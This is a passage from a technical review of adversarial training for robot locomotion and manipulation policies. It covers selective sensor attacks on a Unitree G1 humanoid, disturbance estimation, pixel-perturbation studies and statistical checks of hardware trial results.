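Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall earns the adversary 10 points, nothing else earns any, and λ is 0.1. The policy acts 50 times a second, so attacking constantly for ten seconds would bring a penalty of 500 × 0.1 = 50 points, and the adversary would lose 40 points even if the robot fell. If twenty well-timed attacks caused the fall instead, the penalty would be only 2 points and the adversary would gain 8. It therefore does best by finding the moments when a few errors are enough to make the robot fall.

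Like the ANYmal attack, the training isn't zero-sum. The adversary is trained to increase its own expected reward minus the policy's, so it is rewarded for causing instability as well as bad walking. Zhang, Cao and colleagues argue that a purely zero-sum attacker may stop improving, after which the policy overfits to a weak opponent.

Training starts with a policy that can already do the task and an adversary with random weights. The two then take turns learning, as in RARL. The adversary receives information that the policy lacks, such as the robot's exact velocity in the simulator. The adversary is used only in simulation, so the robot runs the finished policy alone.

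### Constant attack and overcaution

An adversary without the switch would attack at every step. Zhang, Cao and colleagues think this makes a policy too cautious, partly because many of the attacks come when the robot is steady and expose no real weakness. Constant attacks also push the robot into states it would seldom reach in normal use, so the policy gets less practice at ordinary walking and can learn to expect attacks all the time. Saj and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their drone shook.

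To test the idea in simulation, the researchers trained walking policies against constant and selective adversaries at four levels of disturbance. As the level rose, rewards fell faster for the policies trained against constant attack than for those trained against selective attack. The constant-attack policies also did worse without any disturbances, and at higher levels their performance dropped more than that of policies trained with domain randomization.

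The test without disturbances is the more useful of the two because it puts every policy in the same conditions. In the other test, each policy seems to have earned its reward under its own kind of attack, and a robot attacked only some of the time should earn reward more easily. The result without disturbances supports the claim that constant attack harms ordinary walking, but it can't show which policy would better survive a strong attack. The paper presents both results as curves. The researchers didn't run a policy trained against constant attack on the real robot.

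The selective adversary learned to attack more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often during dancing than during simple walking. In one example, it did not attack while the robot was on flat ground, but made the robot fall with a brief attack as the robot prepared to climb stairs.

The movement-copying policy performed better as the penalty λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then worse as λ rose to 10, because the adversary attacked too rarely to provide useful practice. This shows that the number of attacks matters, but not whether their timing does. Training another policy against the same number of attacks at random moments would show whether choosing the moment helps.

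### A simulated attack that random training didn't prepare for

*Keep on Going* reports these success rates in simulation, with walking and movement copying combined:

| Disturbance during the test | Trained without disturbances | Trained with domain randomization | Trained against the selective adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective adversary | 0% | 0% | 95.7% |

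Under random disturbances, the policy trained with randomization and the one trained against the adversary scored 3 points apart, which is less than the reported variation in the randomized policy's score. Under the learned attack, the randomized policy failed every time. The ordinary D'Claw policy showed a similar contrast between random and learned noise.

The 95.7% is less informative than it looks because the paper doesn't describe training a new adversary against the finished policy, which the ANYmal researchers and Nguyen and colleagues did with theirs.

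The adversarially trained walking policy also followed its commanded velocity more closely than the randomized policy. Its average error was 0.19 metres per second, compared with 0.25, without disturbances, and 0.21, compared with 0.28, with random disturbances. The robot's body also tilted less. By these measures, the selective training doesn't seem to have made the policy overcautious.

### Slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass

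Zhang, Cao and colleagues compared the adversarially trained walking policy with the randomized one on the real G1. The robot had to cross each terrain, with no adversary interfering.

The paper exists in more than one version. The first version of *Keep on Going* appeared in July 2025 and the third in November, and the final text followed in conference proceedings in March 2026. An earlier version reported 20 trials on each terrain, while the final text reports five groups of ten. The success rates barely changed:

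| Terrain | Randomized, earlier version | Adversarial, earlier version | Randomized, final version | Adversarial, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% | 82% | 95% |

The average success rate in the final version rises from 65.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 25 percentage points. The paper's headline 40% improvement is relative to the randomized policy's success rate (90.4 is about 38% more than 65.4).

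The gain in points was largest on stairs and slopes, where the randomized policy had failed most often. The gain was more even as a share of that policy's failures on each terrain. Adversarial training removed about 78% of the failures on slopes, 70% on stairs, 76% on gravel, 63% on sand and 72% on grass, so it seems to have helped about as much on loose or soft ground as on steps.

With the adversarially trained policy, the robot tripped and slipped less often on the stairs and slopes, and it coped better with thin ridges between pieces of terrain. With the randomized policy, it often fell at these ridges, which the height map doesn't represent well. If the map's 121 points form an even grid, they are 10 centimetres apart, so a narrow ridge could fall between them. Training against an adversary that distorts the height map gives the policy practice at walking when the map is wrong. This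 may be why the robot recovered more often, but the researchers didn't check by testing a policy trained without the map attacks.

These trials are strong evidence by the standards of this field. Both policies ran on the same robot over the same types of ground, and the baseline was trained with random disturbances from the same range that the adversary used. Most of the other hardware studies lack such a baseline. The terrain also differed from the training attack, so the robot's success on it is evidence that training against artificial errors prepared the policy for real difficulties.

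The details deserve some caution, however. A success rate over 50 trials must be a multiple of 2%, but five of the ten rates in the final version (47%, 71%, 73%, 93% and 95%) aren't. Uneven numbers of trials or calculation errors could explain this, but the paper doesn't explain it. The photographs also carry a different label. An earlier version describes the slopes as 30°, while the final version gives 22°, with almost the same success rates. That could be a corrected measurement or different slopes.

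The simulated errors changed more between versions of the paper than the hardware results did. In an earlier version, the velocity errors without disturbances were 0.206 metres per second for the randomized policy and 0.195 for the adversarial one, a difference of about 5%. In the final version, the difference is 24%, mainly because the randomized policy's error is higher. The success rates in simulation stayed the same. These changes don't overturn the terrain results, but the size of the simulated advantage evidently depends on details of the baseline that the paper doesn't explain.

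### Unequal training is a possible explanation

The adversarial policy starts from a pretrained policy, so it may have had more training in total than the randomized one. For whole-body control, the listed settings are 10,000 iterations in total, with the adversary and the policy alternating every 100. If that total covers both, the policy had about 5,000 iterations of adversarial training on top of its pretraining. The final paper doesn't give the length of the pretraining or the total for the randomized policy, so readers can't tell whether the two policies trained for the same number of iterations.

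Extra training could account for some of the improvement. The adversarial policy tracked its commands better even without disturbances, as a policy trained for longer might. But more training doesn't guarantee a better result, since the simulated policies trained against constant attack performed worse without disturbances.

Extra practice is a less convincing explanation for the result under simulated attack, where the randomized policy failed every time. Random errors seldom fall at the worst moment, so a few thousand more iterations with them would probably not have raised the success rate from 0% to 95.7%. The difference was smaller on real terrain, and longer training with randomization might have closed part of the gap.

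The researchers could fix this with fairly little work by making two copies of the same pretrained policy and training both for the same number of further iterations, one against the adversary and the other with random errors. They could then repeat the terrain trials. Training several copies of each kind would be better still, because separately trained policies can vary a lot, as Laux and colleagues found with their robot arm.

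### A two-minute dance

In the second hardware test, the G1 copied a dance, which lasts 120 seconds in the final version of *Keep on Going*. The randomized policy accumulated errors until the robot lost its balance at 65 seconds. The adversarially trained policy completed the dance, and its joint-tracking error was 32% lower.

An earlier version describes a 48-second dance in which the randomized policy failed at 26 seconds. In the final version, the dance lasts 120 seconds and the failure comes at 65, both exactly 2.5 times the earlier figures. A new, longer dance would be unlikely to produce such a match. A simpler explanation is that the researchers plotted the same run again with a different time scale, perhaps after correcting the frame rate. The paper doesn't mention the change, so it is unsafe to count the two versions as separate tests.

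The dance is weaker evidence than the terrain trials because the paper shows one error curve for each policy and doesn't give the number of runs. The randomized policy's fall at 65 seconds could reflect a lasting weakness or a single bad landing. Errors also tend to grow before a fall, so part of the 32% may come from the same event that ended the run. Repeating the dance ten times with each policy would give a failure rate and show whether the falls happen at the same point.

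### Arms and legs as each other's disturbance

A humanoid also disturbs itself, because the rest of its body recoils when it throws its arms forward. For example, if two 4-kilogram arms go from rest to 2 metres per second in 0.2 seconds, they gain 16 newton-seconds of momentum and push back on the rest of the body with an average force of 80 newtons. Without any help from the feet, a 50-kilogram body would move backwards at 0.32 metres per second. A robot that copies dances or lifts objects has to walk through disturbances like this all the time.

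*Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ALMI, a training method built around this problem. Shi and Liu's group is different from the one that attacked ANYmal. They argue that a single policy that copies whole-body movement tends to copy accurately at the expense of balance. The robot then often falls in practice, and its unsteady lower body also disrupts the arms' movement.

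ALMI controls the robot with two policies, which it trains in turn. The lower-body policy learns to follow a commanded velocity and stay steady while the upper body moves, and the upper-body policy learns to copy recorded movements while the legs move. Shi, Liu and colleagues ran both policies on a full-size Unitree H1 and report robust walking and accurate motion tracking on the robot and in simulation.

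Unlike in the selective attack, both halves stay on the robot after training, and each has a useful job. The robot can also physically produce the disturbances, so the method avoids choosing forces that never occur in use. But the range of disturbances is narrow. Swinging arms can imitate some effects of a push or a heavy load, but they can't make a floor slippery or add an error to a sensor reading.

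Good performance on the H1 shows that the two policies can work together outside the simulator, but adversarial training may not be responsible for it. Splitting control between two policies could help by itself, because each has a simpler task and the lower body's reward no longer competes with the reward for copying arm movements. The right baseline for testing this would keep the two policies but train the lower one while the arms replayed randomly chosen recorded movements. Experimenters could then count falls as both versions walked at the same speeds and performed the same new arm movements.

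A second test could measure whether the ALMI policy also does better when someone pushes the robot's body or puts a weight in one hand. We should see this improvement if practice against its own arms prepares a robot for disturbances in general. If the policy does better only during arm movements, the robot has learned a useful but specialised skill.

### Measuring the disturbance on a G1

A robot can also become more robust without an adversary, by estimating what is disturbing it. Saj and colleagues did this for a small drone with a learned estimator. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does it for a Unitree G1, the same robot model as in the terrain trials, with an estimator that is derived from the equations of motion and needs no force sensors.

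The estimate relies on momentum. A force changes a body's momentum, so if the momentum changes by more or less than the motors and gravity can explain, something else must be acting on the robot. In the equations of a jointed robot, the momentum is p = M(q)v, where M is the inertia matrix for the pose q, and v is the list of body and joint speeds. It changes at the rate

$$\dot p=\tau_m+\beta+\tau_e$$

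Here $\tau_m$ is the effect of the motors, β covers gravity and forces from the robot's own motion, and $\tau_e$ is the unknown disturbance. If the motors and gravity should raise the robot's forward momentum by 30 newton-seconds every second, but it rises by only 10, a force of 20 newtons must be pushing the robot backwards.

Calculating $\dot p$ directly would require acceleration measurements, which are noisy. Lyu and colleagues instead use an observer, a formula that keeps correcting its own estimate:

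$$\dot{\hat\tau}_e=K_o(\tau_e-\hat\tau_e)$$

The true disturbance $\tau_e$ is unknown, but the formula can be rearranged to use only the momentum and the known motor and gravity terms. The gain $K_o$ sets how quickly the estimate is corrected. With a gain of 10 per second, for instance, the estimate would reach 63% of a sudden steady push after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds. A higher gain would respond faster but magnify sensor noise, so the researchers also smooth the estimate before the policy receives it.

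The estimate includes modelling errors as well as pushes, because unexpected joint friction appears as extra torque. RARL also treats modelling errors as forces, but it trains a policy in advance to handle forces of every kind, whereas ADAPT estimates the force acting now.

Lyu and colleagues first trained the policy to walk without disturbances, with the estimate already among its inputs. The simulator then applied gradually increasing forces to selected parts of the body. No network chose these forces to exploit the policy's weaknesses.

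On the real G1, they first tested the observer alone. The robot walked at a commanded 0.8 metres per second while the software added known torques to joints in the arms and waist. The observer's estimate didn't influence the policy during this test, so the experimenters could compare it with the added torques, and they report that it followed them accurately. Adding known torques is a useful check because the size of a person's push is usually unknown.

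ADAPT followed its commanded velocity more closely and drifted less under external forces than a policy that received only the usual readings of the robot's own movement. The tests included pushes on the torso, pushes while the robot stood still and unequal weights in its hands. ADAPT had never been trained with unequal hand weights, but it shifted the robot's posture to compensate.

This shows that a G1 can gain robustness against forces without a learned adversary. It doesn't settle whether ADAPT is better than selective attacks, because ADAPT was compared with a policy that lacked the force estimate, and the robot did different tasks in the two studies. The methods also address different problems. ADAPT relies on the velocity of the robot's body, which it calculates from laser scanner data. If that measurement suddenly became wrong by 0.1 metres per second on a 30-kilogram body, an observer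 with a gain of 10 per second would briefly register a false force of 0.1 × 30 × 10 = 30 newtons, before smoothing.

The selective adversary attacks sensor readings, so training against it could teach an ADAPT policy to ignore false forces like this one. One could test this directly by training the ADAPT policy with and without selective attacks on its velocity reading, then running both versions on the same G1 with the same pushes and deliberate sensor errors.

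## How much robustness carried over from simulation to the robot

The G1 crossed real terrain more often after training against a selective adversary, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues had tested it against different disturbances in simulation. Nobody can tell, then, how much of the simulated advantage carried over to the robot. Most of the other experiments have similar gaps. The table compares them on four questions: whether the policy worked on the robot, whether it beat a matched baseline there, whether the physical disturbance was of the kind used in training, and whether the experimenters measured the same disturbance in simulation and on the robot. It leaves out Lutter and colleagues' pendulums and Goel and colleagues' printed objects because neither team trained a second network to attack the policy.

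| Experiment | Worked on the robot? | Beat a matched baseline there? | Disturbance of the training kind? | Same disturbance measured in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter, grasping | Yes | Beat a baseline that also differed in other ways | None in the final test | No simulator used |
| Pendulum with two motors | Yes | Yes | Blows yes, added weights no | Not reported as success rates |
| KUKA arm, tangled objects | Yes | Yes | Yes, starting positions | Yes |
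| D'Claw | Yes | Yes, in a demonstration | Yes, the adversary itself | Unclear which rates are physical |
| Franka arm, moving target | Yes | Not reported | Yes, but slower | No |
| Racing quadrotor | Yes | Not reported | No, payloads | Not reported |
| ANYmal (Shi and colleagues) | Yes | Beat its own earlier version only | Yes, false tilt readings and commands | Yes, as fall or no fall |
| TopA | Yes | Faster, but training may have differed | None reported | Not reported |
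| Aliengo and A1 (Long and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | Partly, pushes by hand | Not reported |
| S40 and Go2 filter (Nguyen and colleagues) | Yes | The fallback network did | Yes, pulls by hand | No |
| Go2, MAGICS (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Beat ISAACS, which also trained against an adversary | Yes, pulls by hand | Not reported |
| Go2, gap jump (Oh and colleagues) | Yes | Not reported | None reported | Not reported |
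| Go2 against a person | Yes | Not reported | No, a human opponent | No |
| G1, selective attack | Yes | Yes, but training may have differed | No, real terrain | No |
| H1, arms against legs | Yes | Not reported | Yes, its own arm movements | Not reported |

Every policy worked on its robot, so adversarial training doesn't prevent transfer. But policies trained only with domain randomization also transfer well, so this doesn't show that adversarial training helps. The baselines for the G1 and for Nguyen and colleagues' fallback network are the most informative because they were trained with random disturbances, while the pendulum, KUKA and D'Claw baselines were trained with none.

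### Calculating a retained share

Suppose S is a policy's success rate in simulation and H is its success rate on the robot under the same disturbance. The share of the adversary's benefit that carried over is

$$\rho=\frac{H_{\text{adv}}-H_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{base}}}$$

where "adv" is the adversarially trained policy and "base" is the matched baseline. A value of 1 means that the whole benefit carried over, and 0 means that none of it did.

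Laux and colleagues' KUKA arm is the only case with success rates both with and without adversarial training, in simulation and on the robot. On the new starting positions, adversarial training raised success from 17% to 39.7% in simulation and from 10% to 41.7% on the arm. The retained share is therefore about 140% (31.7 ÷ 22.7). This doesn't show that the benefit was larger on the arm, because the policies varied so much that moving the hardware gain down or up by one standard error would put the share below 60% or above 220%. Still, at least some of the benefit probably carried over to the arm.

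The G1 results show why the disturbance has to be the same in simulation and on the robot. Adversarial training improved success on real terrain by 25 percentage points. In simulation, it improved success by 3 points under random errors and by 95.7 points under the learned attack. The hardware gain is about 830% of the first simulated gain and 26% of the second, but neither percentage measures how much robustness carried over, because walking on gravel and receiving false sensor readings are different tests.

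### Why forces are so hard to reproduce

A simulated adversary can push a robot at any point and at any time, but people testing a real robot have to push it by hand or pull on a rope, so the forces rarely match.

Experimenters also can't put a real robot back into exactly the same state to compare two pushes. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) lists resetting to a chosen state, and trying several outcomes from it, among the actions that only a simulator allows. A real robot's next stride will differ slightly from the one in which it was pushed, so the same push may have a different effect.

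Some disturbances avoid these problems. Gu and colleagues could apply a known torque with their pendulum's second motor, and Laux and colleagues could put the objects back into chosen tangles. False sensor readings and altered motor commands are easier still, because software can add them on the real robot just as it does in simulation. Nearly all of the G1 adversary's disturbances were of this kind. Testing them on the real G1 looks feasible and would have allowed a direct comparison with the simulated attack. The researchers would have had to estimate the robot's velocity, which the adversary received exactly in simulation, or train an adversary without it.

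### The ANYmal attack comes closest

Among the tests of learned attacks, the one on ANYmal's orientation readings comes closest to a like-for-like comparison of simulation and robot. The original policy's breaking point was between 2° and 3° in both, so the real one could be anywhere from two-thirds to one and a half times the simulated one. That is decent agreement, but not a precise measurement.

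After retraining, the policy withstood errors of up to 5° both in simulation and on the robot, so its breaking point had risen by at least two-thirds. To calculate what share of the robustness carried over, Shi and colleagues would have had to keep raising the error limit until both the simulated and the real robot fell. Stopping at the largest realistic error is sensible for an engineer but leaves the exact size of the improvement unknown.

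Pinto and colleagues trained and tested their Baxter without a simulator, so there was no transfer to measure.

### Other reasons a robot might do better

A policy can do better on hardware after adversarial training for reasons other than the adversary. The simplest is extra training, which could account for part of the gains on ANYmal, TopA and the G1.

Domain randomization is another possible explanation, since most of these teams used it alongside the adversary. It alone may explain, for example, how Long and colleagues' robot coped with the greased surface.

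A policy may also transfer well because the simulator closely matches the robot, in which case almost any competent policy should. Comparing the policy with a matched baseline from the same simulator rules this explanation out, but comparing it with a PID controller or a manufacturer's controller doesn't. Oh and colleagues included learned forces in training partly to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and the real Go2's jump is consistent with that having worked. But they don't report whether a filter trained without those forces could make the jump on the real robot, so it might have done just as well.

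The quality of the simulator could also change how useful an adversary is. If the simulator leaves out the delay between a command and the motor's response, an adversary that corrupts commands might partly make up for the omission. The adversary would then add less once engineers modelled the delay properly. These studies don't test that idea, because none compares the same training methods in a better and a worse simulator.

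The result also depends on the choice of test. In the D'Claw results at an amplitude of 0.5, adversarial training improved performance by 10 percentage points under random noise and by 84 under the learned attack. A test that resembles the training attack will usually make the adversarially trained policy look more robust than it is, while a test outside the training bound can make it look less robust, as the control delay on the Furuta pendulum did.

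### An experiment that would isolate the adversary

One well-designed experiment could separate most of these explanations:

1. Train a single policy until it can do the task, then make three copies.
2. Train all three for the same number of further iterations, in the same simulator and with the same domain randomization. One copy faces a learned adversary. Another faces random disturbances of the same type, maximum size and average strength, which change equally slowly. The last gets no additional disturbances.
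3. Repeat the whole process from several random starts.
4. Train new adversaries against each finished policy, using disturbances that software can reproduce on the robot.
5. Run these attacks in simulation and on the robot, without telling the operator which policy is loaded.
6. Test every policy on something that none of them practised with, such as a slippery floor or an uneven load.

Comparing the copy trained with learned disturbances to the copy trained with random ones would show what the adversary added. Comparing the copy trained with random disturbances to the copy trained with none would show the value of training with disturbances at all. Comparing the copy trained with none to the original policy would show the effect of extra training.

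Experimenters could score robustness with a method used in simulation by Shi and colleagues, who trained adversaries under many different force limits and gave each adversary the current limit as an input. They then lowered the limit until the walking policy withstood the attack. The lowest limit that still causes a fall is a more useful result than "robust" or "not robust", and experimenters can compare it between simulation and hardware.

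Shi and colleagues found other weaknesses by changing the adversary's reward. With one set of reward weights, the adversary made ANYmal's body hit a front leg, and with another it overloaded a knee motor. A fair test would therefore include several such attacks on each policy and count all of these outcomes as failures.

### A robot that got worse

The clearest physical evidence against adversarial training comes from work on a different kind of adversary. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a four-wheeled carrier robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. The person uses hand gestures to tell the robot to start or stop following. One network recognises the gestures in camera images, and another steers the robot using a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with a laser.

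They trained the gesture network on 1,825 images, each showing an "enable" gesture, a "disable" gesture or neither. The training objective was

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\mu\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\mu),\,y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its correct label, μ is a change to the pixels, and $\mathcal L$ measures the error of the network $f_\theta$. This resembles the max-min game in RARL, but no second network learns to play it. For each image, the software calculates whether making each pixel value slightly higher or lower would increase the error, then changes every value by ε in the harmful direction. With ε set to 2, each colour value moves by 2 steps on a scale of 256, which people can't see.

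The team then ran the robot through seven scenarios, including direct sunlight, artificial lighting and an operator in a surgical mask. They counted misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot's mode:

| Pixel change in training (ε) | Accuracy on unaltered validation images | Misread gestures on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 18 |

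At ε = 2, the robot misread gestures in all seven scenarios. The network hadn't learned to resist the attack in training either, since its accuracy on altered training images was only 32.5%, about the same as guessing randomly among three options. Lechner and colleagues retrained only the last few layers of an existing network, which may have left it too little freedom to learn the harder task.

The steering network received 541 distance readings and chose one of seven movements, such as staying still or turning left while driving forwards. Here the aim was to guarantee that the robot wouldn't drive forwards into something directly in front of it. Lechner and colleagues defined sets of readings that indicate an obstacle and added a penalty for the worst error anywhere in each set:

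$$\min_\theta\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_j}\mathcal L\big(z_j,f_\theta(\tilde x)\big)\right]$$

The $D_j$ are the obstacle sets, $z_j$ is a safe action such as staying still or reversing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The software calculated an upper limit on the worst error, so a network that met the target was proven to meet it for every reading in those sets. At level 1, an obstacle meant three neighbouring laser readings below 20 centimetres. At level 2, one short reading was enough. Level 3 also covered cases where the other readings were longer.

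| Steering network | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The networks at levels 1 and 2 failed only while driving forwards, close to the situations covered by the safety rule. At level 1, the robot couldn't get round some boxes or along a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed to pass through a gate. Lechner and colleagues argue that the training moves errors out of the protected sets and into neighbouring situations. They also prove a version of this claim, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion, namely that the error on ordinary data can't fall below the limit enforced inside the sets.

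Unlike many of the others, this study tested an ordinarily trained baseline on a physical robot. But nobody attacked the robot during the seven scenarios, so the results measure any loss in normal performance from adversarial training but don't show whether it protects the robot against attacks. Adversarial training did help the steering network. Altered readings could make the ordinarily trained version choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away, but the safety-trained versions were immune to that attack.

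### Can larger networks avoid the cost?

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer methods would remove the penalty. They trained 456 models for simulated driving, gesture recognition and LiDAR steering, but did no new runs on a physical robot.

The driving networks learned to steer from camera images recorded in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues ran each network 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most of the ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. No network trained against large pixel changes could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn and at night, which the training data didn't include, so it didn't make the networks more robust in general.

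On the LiDAR task, making the network about 16 times larger improved accuracy by only a few points. The best safety-trained network reached 78.7%, below the 80% that the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary.

The gesture results are more encouraging. Here the researchers retrained all the layers and collected 459 new images to approximate real use. The table gives a selection of the results. Accuracy under attack comes from a separate validation set, with each colour value changed by up to 8 steps:

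| Network and training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarial (ε = 2) | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial with weight perturbation (ε = 8) | 88.9% | 89.7% |

ResNet50 is the type of network used on the carrier robot, and ViT-Small and ViT-Large are vision transformers, a newer design. Weight perturbation means that training also disturbs the network's internal weights. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. The last row seems to conflict with this conclusion. The robust ViT-Large was about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary ViT-Large and much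 better under attack. The conclusion fits the driving and LiDAR results much better.

### What pixel attacks can say about learned adversaries

These studies are only indirect evidence about learned adversaries. The software calculated a separate change for each input, and no adversary learned a sequence of disturbances that would gradually unbalance a robot. The networks also learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error in a simulator. Calculated changes to every pixel imitate a deliberate attacker, whereas a robot's tilt reading can be off by 3° during an ordinary walk.

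The studies are still relevant because the ANYmal and G1 adversaries corrupted sensor readings too. Neither robot showed a comparable loss. ANYmal followed its commands about as accurately after retraining as before, and the G1 did better on real terrain. One plausible reason for ANYmal's result is that attacks were less frequent in training. Its simulated robots had a 5% chance of facing the adversary, while the gesture network's training objective replaced every image with an altered one. Another is that ANYmal's attacks were more realistic, because the limits on its sensor errors were based on errors measured on the robot. Nobody has tested either explanation by varying the frequency or realism of the attacks on one physical robot.

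### Studies that never left the simulator

Simulated results can show that a training method works in principle, but they aren't evidence for or against transfer to a real robot. For example, in *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training*, Tang, Tan and Harada (2020) trained a simulated Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, to chase a floating dot that learned to escape. Some dots waited for the robot to come close and then dodged, so that it ran past them.

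Tang and colleagues trained the robot against a growing collection of these dots and tested it on eight it had not faced in training. It caught them in 98% of episodes. A robot trained against one learned dot caught them in 51%, and robots trained on three hand-designed arrangements of targets did so in 13% to 30%. These large differences support training against a varied group of opponents.

The dot was an opponent for the simulated robot to catch, and it never pushed the robot or corrupted its sensors. The simulator also gave the robot the dot's exact relative position, which a real Laikago would have to estimate while running and turning sharply. Tang and colleagues left deployment on the real robot to future research, so there is no hardware result to compare with the 98% in simulation, and the share that would carry over is unknown.

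## How the results were reported and how strong they are

Six of the projects that trained an adversary published counts of successes and failures on a physical robot: those with the Baxter, the KUKA arm, the Franka arm, the S40 and Go2 safety filter, the Go2 that played against a person, and the G1. The D'Claw project may be a seventh, if the attempts in its table were made on a physical robot. The rest reported graphs of reward or force, average errors, completion times, or a few selected video clips.

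The trial counts are mostly small, from 5 per object on the Franka arm to 100 per network on the Baxter. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that robotics evaluations usually have only 10 to 60 trials per setting, because a person has to reset the scene after every attempt and large policies run slowly.

### What the experimenters recorded

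A number called the seed sets the random weights from which a network starts training. Laux and colleagues tested five separately trained policies of each kind on their real arm. Pinto and colleagues don't mention testing more than one network per method on hardware, and neither does *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version of *Keep on Going*.

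The papers don't mention blinding either, which means keeping the tester from knowing which policy is loaded. A tester who knows can easily favour one policy without meaning to, for instance by placing an object a little more conveniently. The risk is greater in the tests on four-legged robots, where a person also supplied the disturbance by pushing the robot or pulling a rope. Nguyen et al. and Wang et al. at least measured the force.

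Some definitions of failure are more precise than others. The Baxter had to lift an object 30 centimetres, which is easy to judge. For the G1, Zhang and colleagues describe the success rate as the share of runs in which the robot survives the terrain. That definition doesn't specify how they scored a run if the robot stopped at the foot of the stairs or a handler steadied it. People do disagree about such cases. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of its authors watching a robot pour ice into a sink, then put the cup down clumsily and tip it over. Two called the run a failure and the third called it a success.

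Long and colleagues promised to release their code, while Pinto and colleagues link to a video but not to code or trial records. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that researchers often publish training data and models but seldom publish recordings of the evaluation runs. Those recordings may be more useful than the data and models for checking a claim about robustness, since an outsider could use them to count the falls.

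### The grasping result, calculated two ways

The Baxter lifted unfamiliar objects in 68 of 100 tries without adversarial training and 82 of 100 with it. Pinto and colleagues give no margin of error, but their counts are enough to calculate one.

The simplest method treats each set of 100 tries as independent, like 100 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is then

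$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.32}{100}+\frac{0.82\times0.18}{100}}\approx0.060$$

or 6.0 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, so it runs from 14 − 11.8 to 14 + 11.8, or about 2 to 26 points. It excludes zero, which is the usual standard for a statistically significant result.

The separate 95% intervals for the two success rates (59% to 77% and 74% to 90%) overlap. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), an evaluation of robot manipulation policies, warns that readers often take such an overlap to mean that a difference isn't significant. The interval for the difference itself shows whether it is significant.

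The bigger problem is that the 100 tries involved only ten objects, and ten tries on one object are not ten independent tests. In the weak-grip test, the robot without adversarial training succeeded in 47% of its tries overall. If every try had that chance of success, ten straight failures on a given object would happen about once in 570 times. But all six networks failed every time with the ring toy. The outcome depended largely on the object, so after a few tries, more tries with the same object added little information about how the robot would handle others.

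The alternative is to treat each object as one data point. With the strong grip, the changes in successes out of ten were:

- water gun 2: +5
- tennis pack: +4
- plush toy: +4
- water gun 1: +3
- turtle toy: +2
- hand tool: −4
- the other four objects: 0

The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 2.72. Dividing by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 0.86. With only ten data points, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26, so the interval is

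$$1.4\pm2.26\times0.86\approx-0.5\ \text{to}\ 3.3$$

successes out of ten, or about −5 to 33 percentage points. This interval includes zero.

This method assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with ten objects. A sign-flipping test avoids that assumption. If adversarial training had no effect, each object's difference would be equally likely to have the opposite sign. There are 64 ways to assign signs to the six non-zero differences, and 12 of them give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the training has no effect, is 12/64, or 0.19.

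The interval of about 4 to 24 points applies only to whether the robot got better at lifting these ten objects. The paper's claim is about novel objects in general, so the wider interval is the right one to use.

The weak-grip test provides stronger evidence. Success rose from 47% to 65%. The same object-by-object calculation gives an interval of about 4 to 32 points for the gain, and a sign-flipping test gives a p-value of 0.03. Seven objects improved, one got slightly worse and two stayed the same. Both tests used the same ten objects, so neither independently confirms the other. Together they make a benefit likely, but they don't show whether it is closer to 5 points or 30.

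### Five terrains and one humanoid

The success rates in the earlier version of the G1 paper are better to test because they all correspond to whole numbers of successes, while some in the final version do not.

Fisher's exact test suits small counts like these. On stairs, the G1 succeeded 9 times out of 20 with the randomized policy and 17 out of 20 with the adversarially trained one. Across both policies, that makes 26 successes and 14 failures. Suppose the choice of policy made no difference. The 26 successes would then fall at random among the 40 trials, and the chance that exactly x of them belonged to the randomized policy would be

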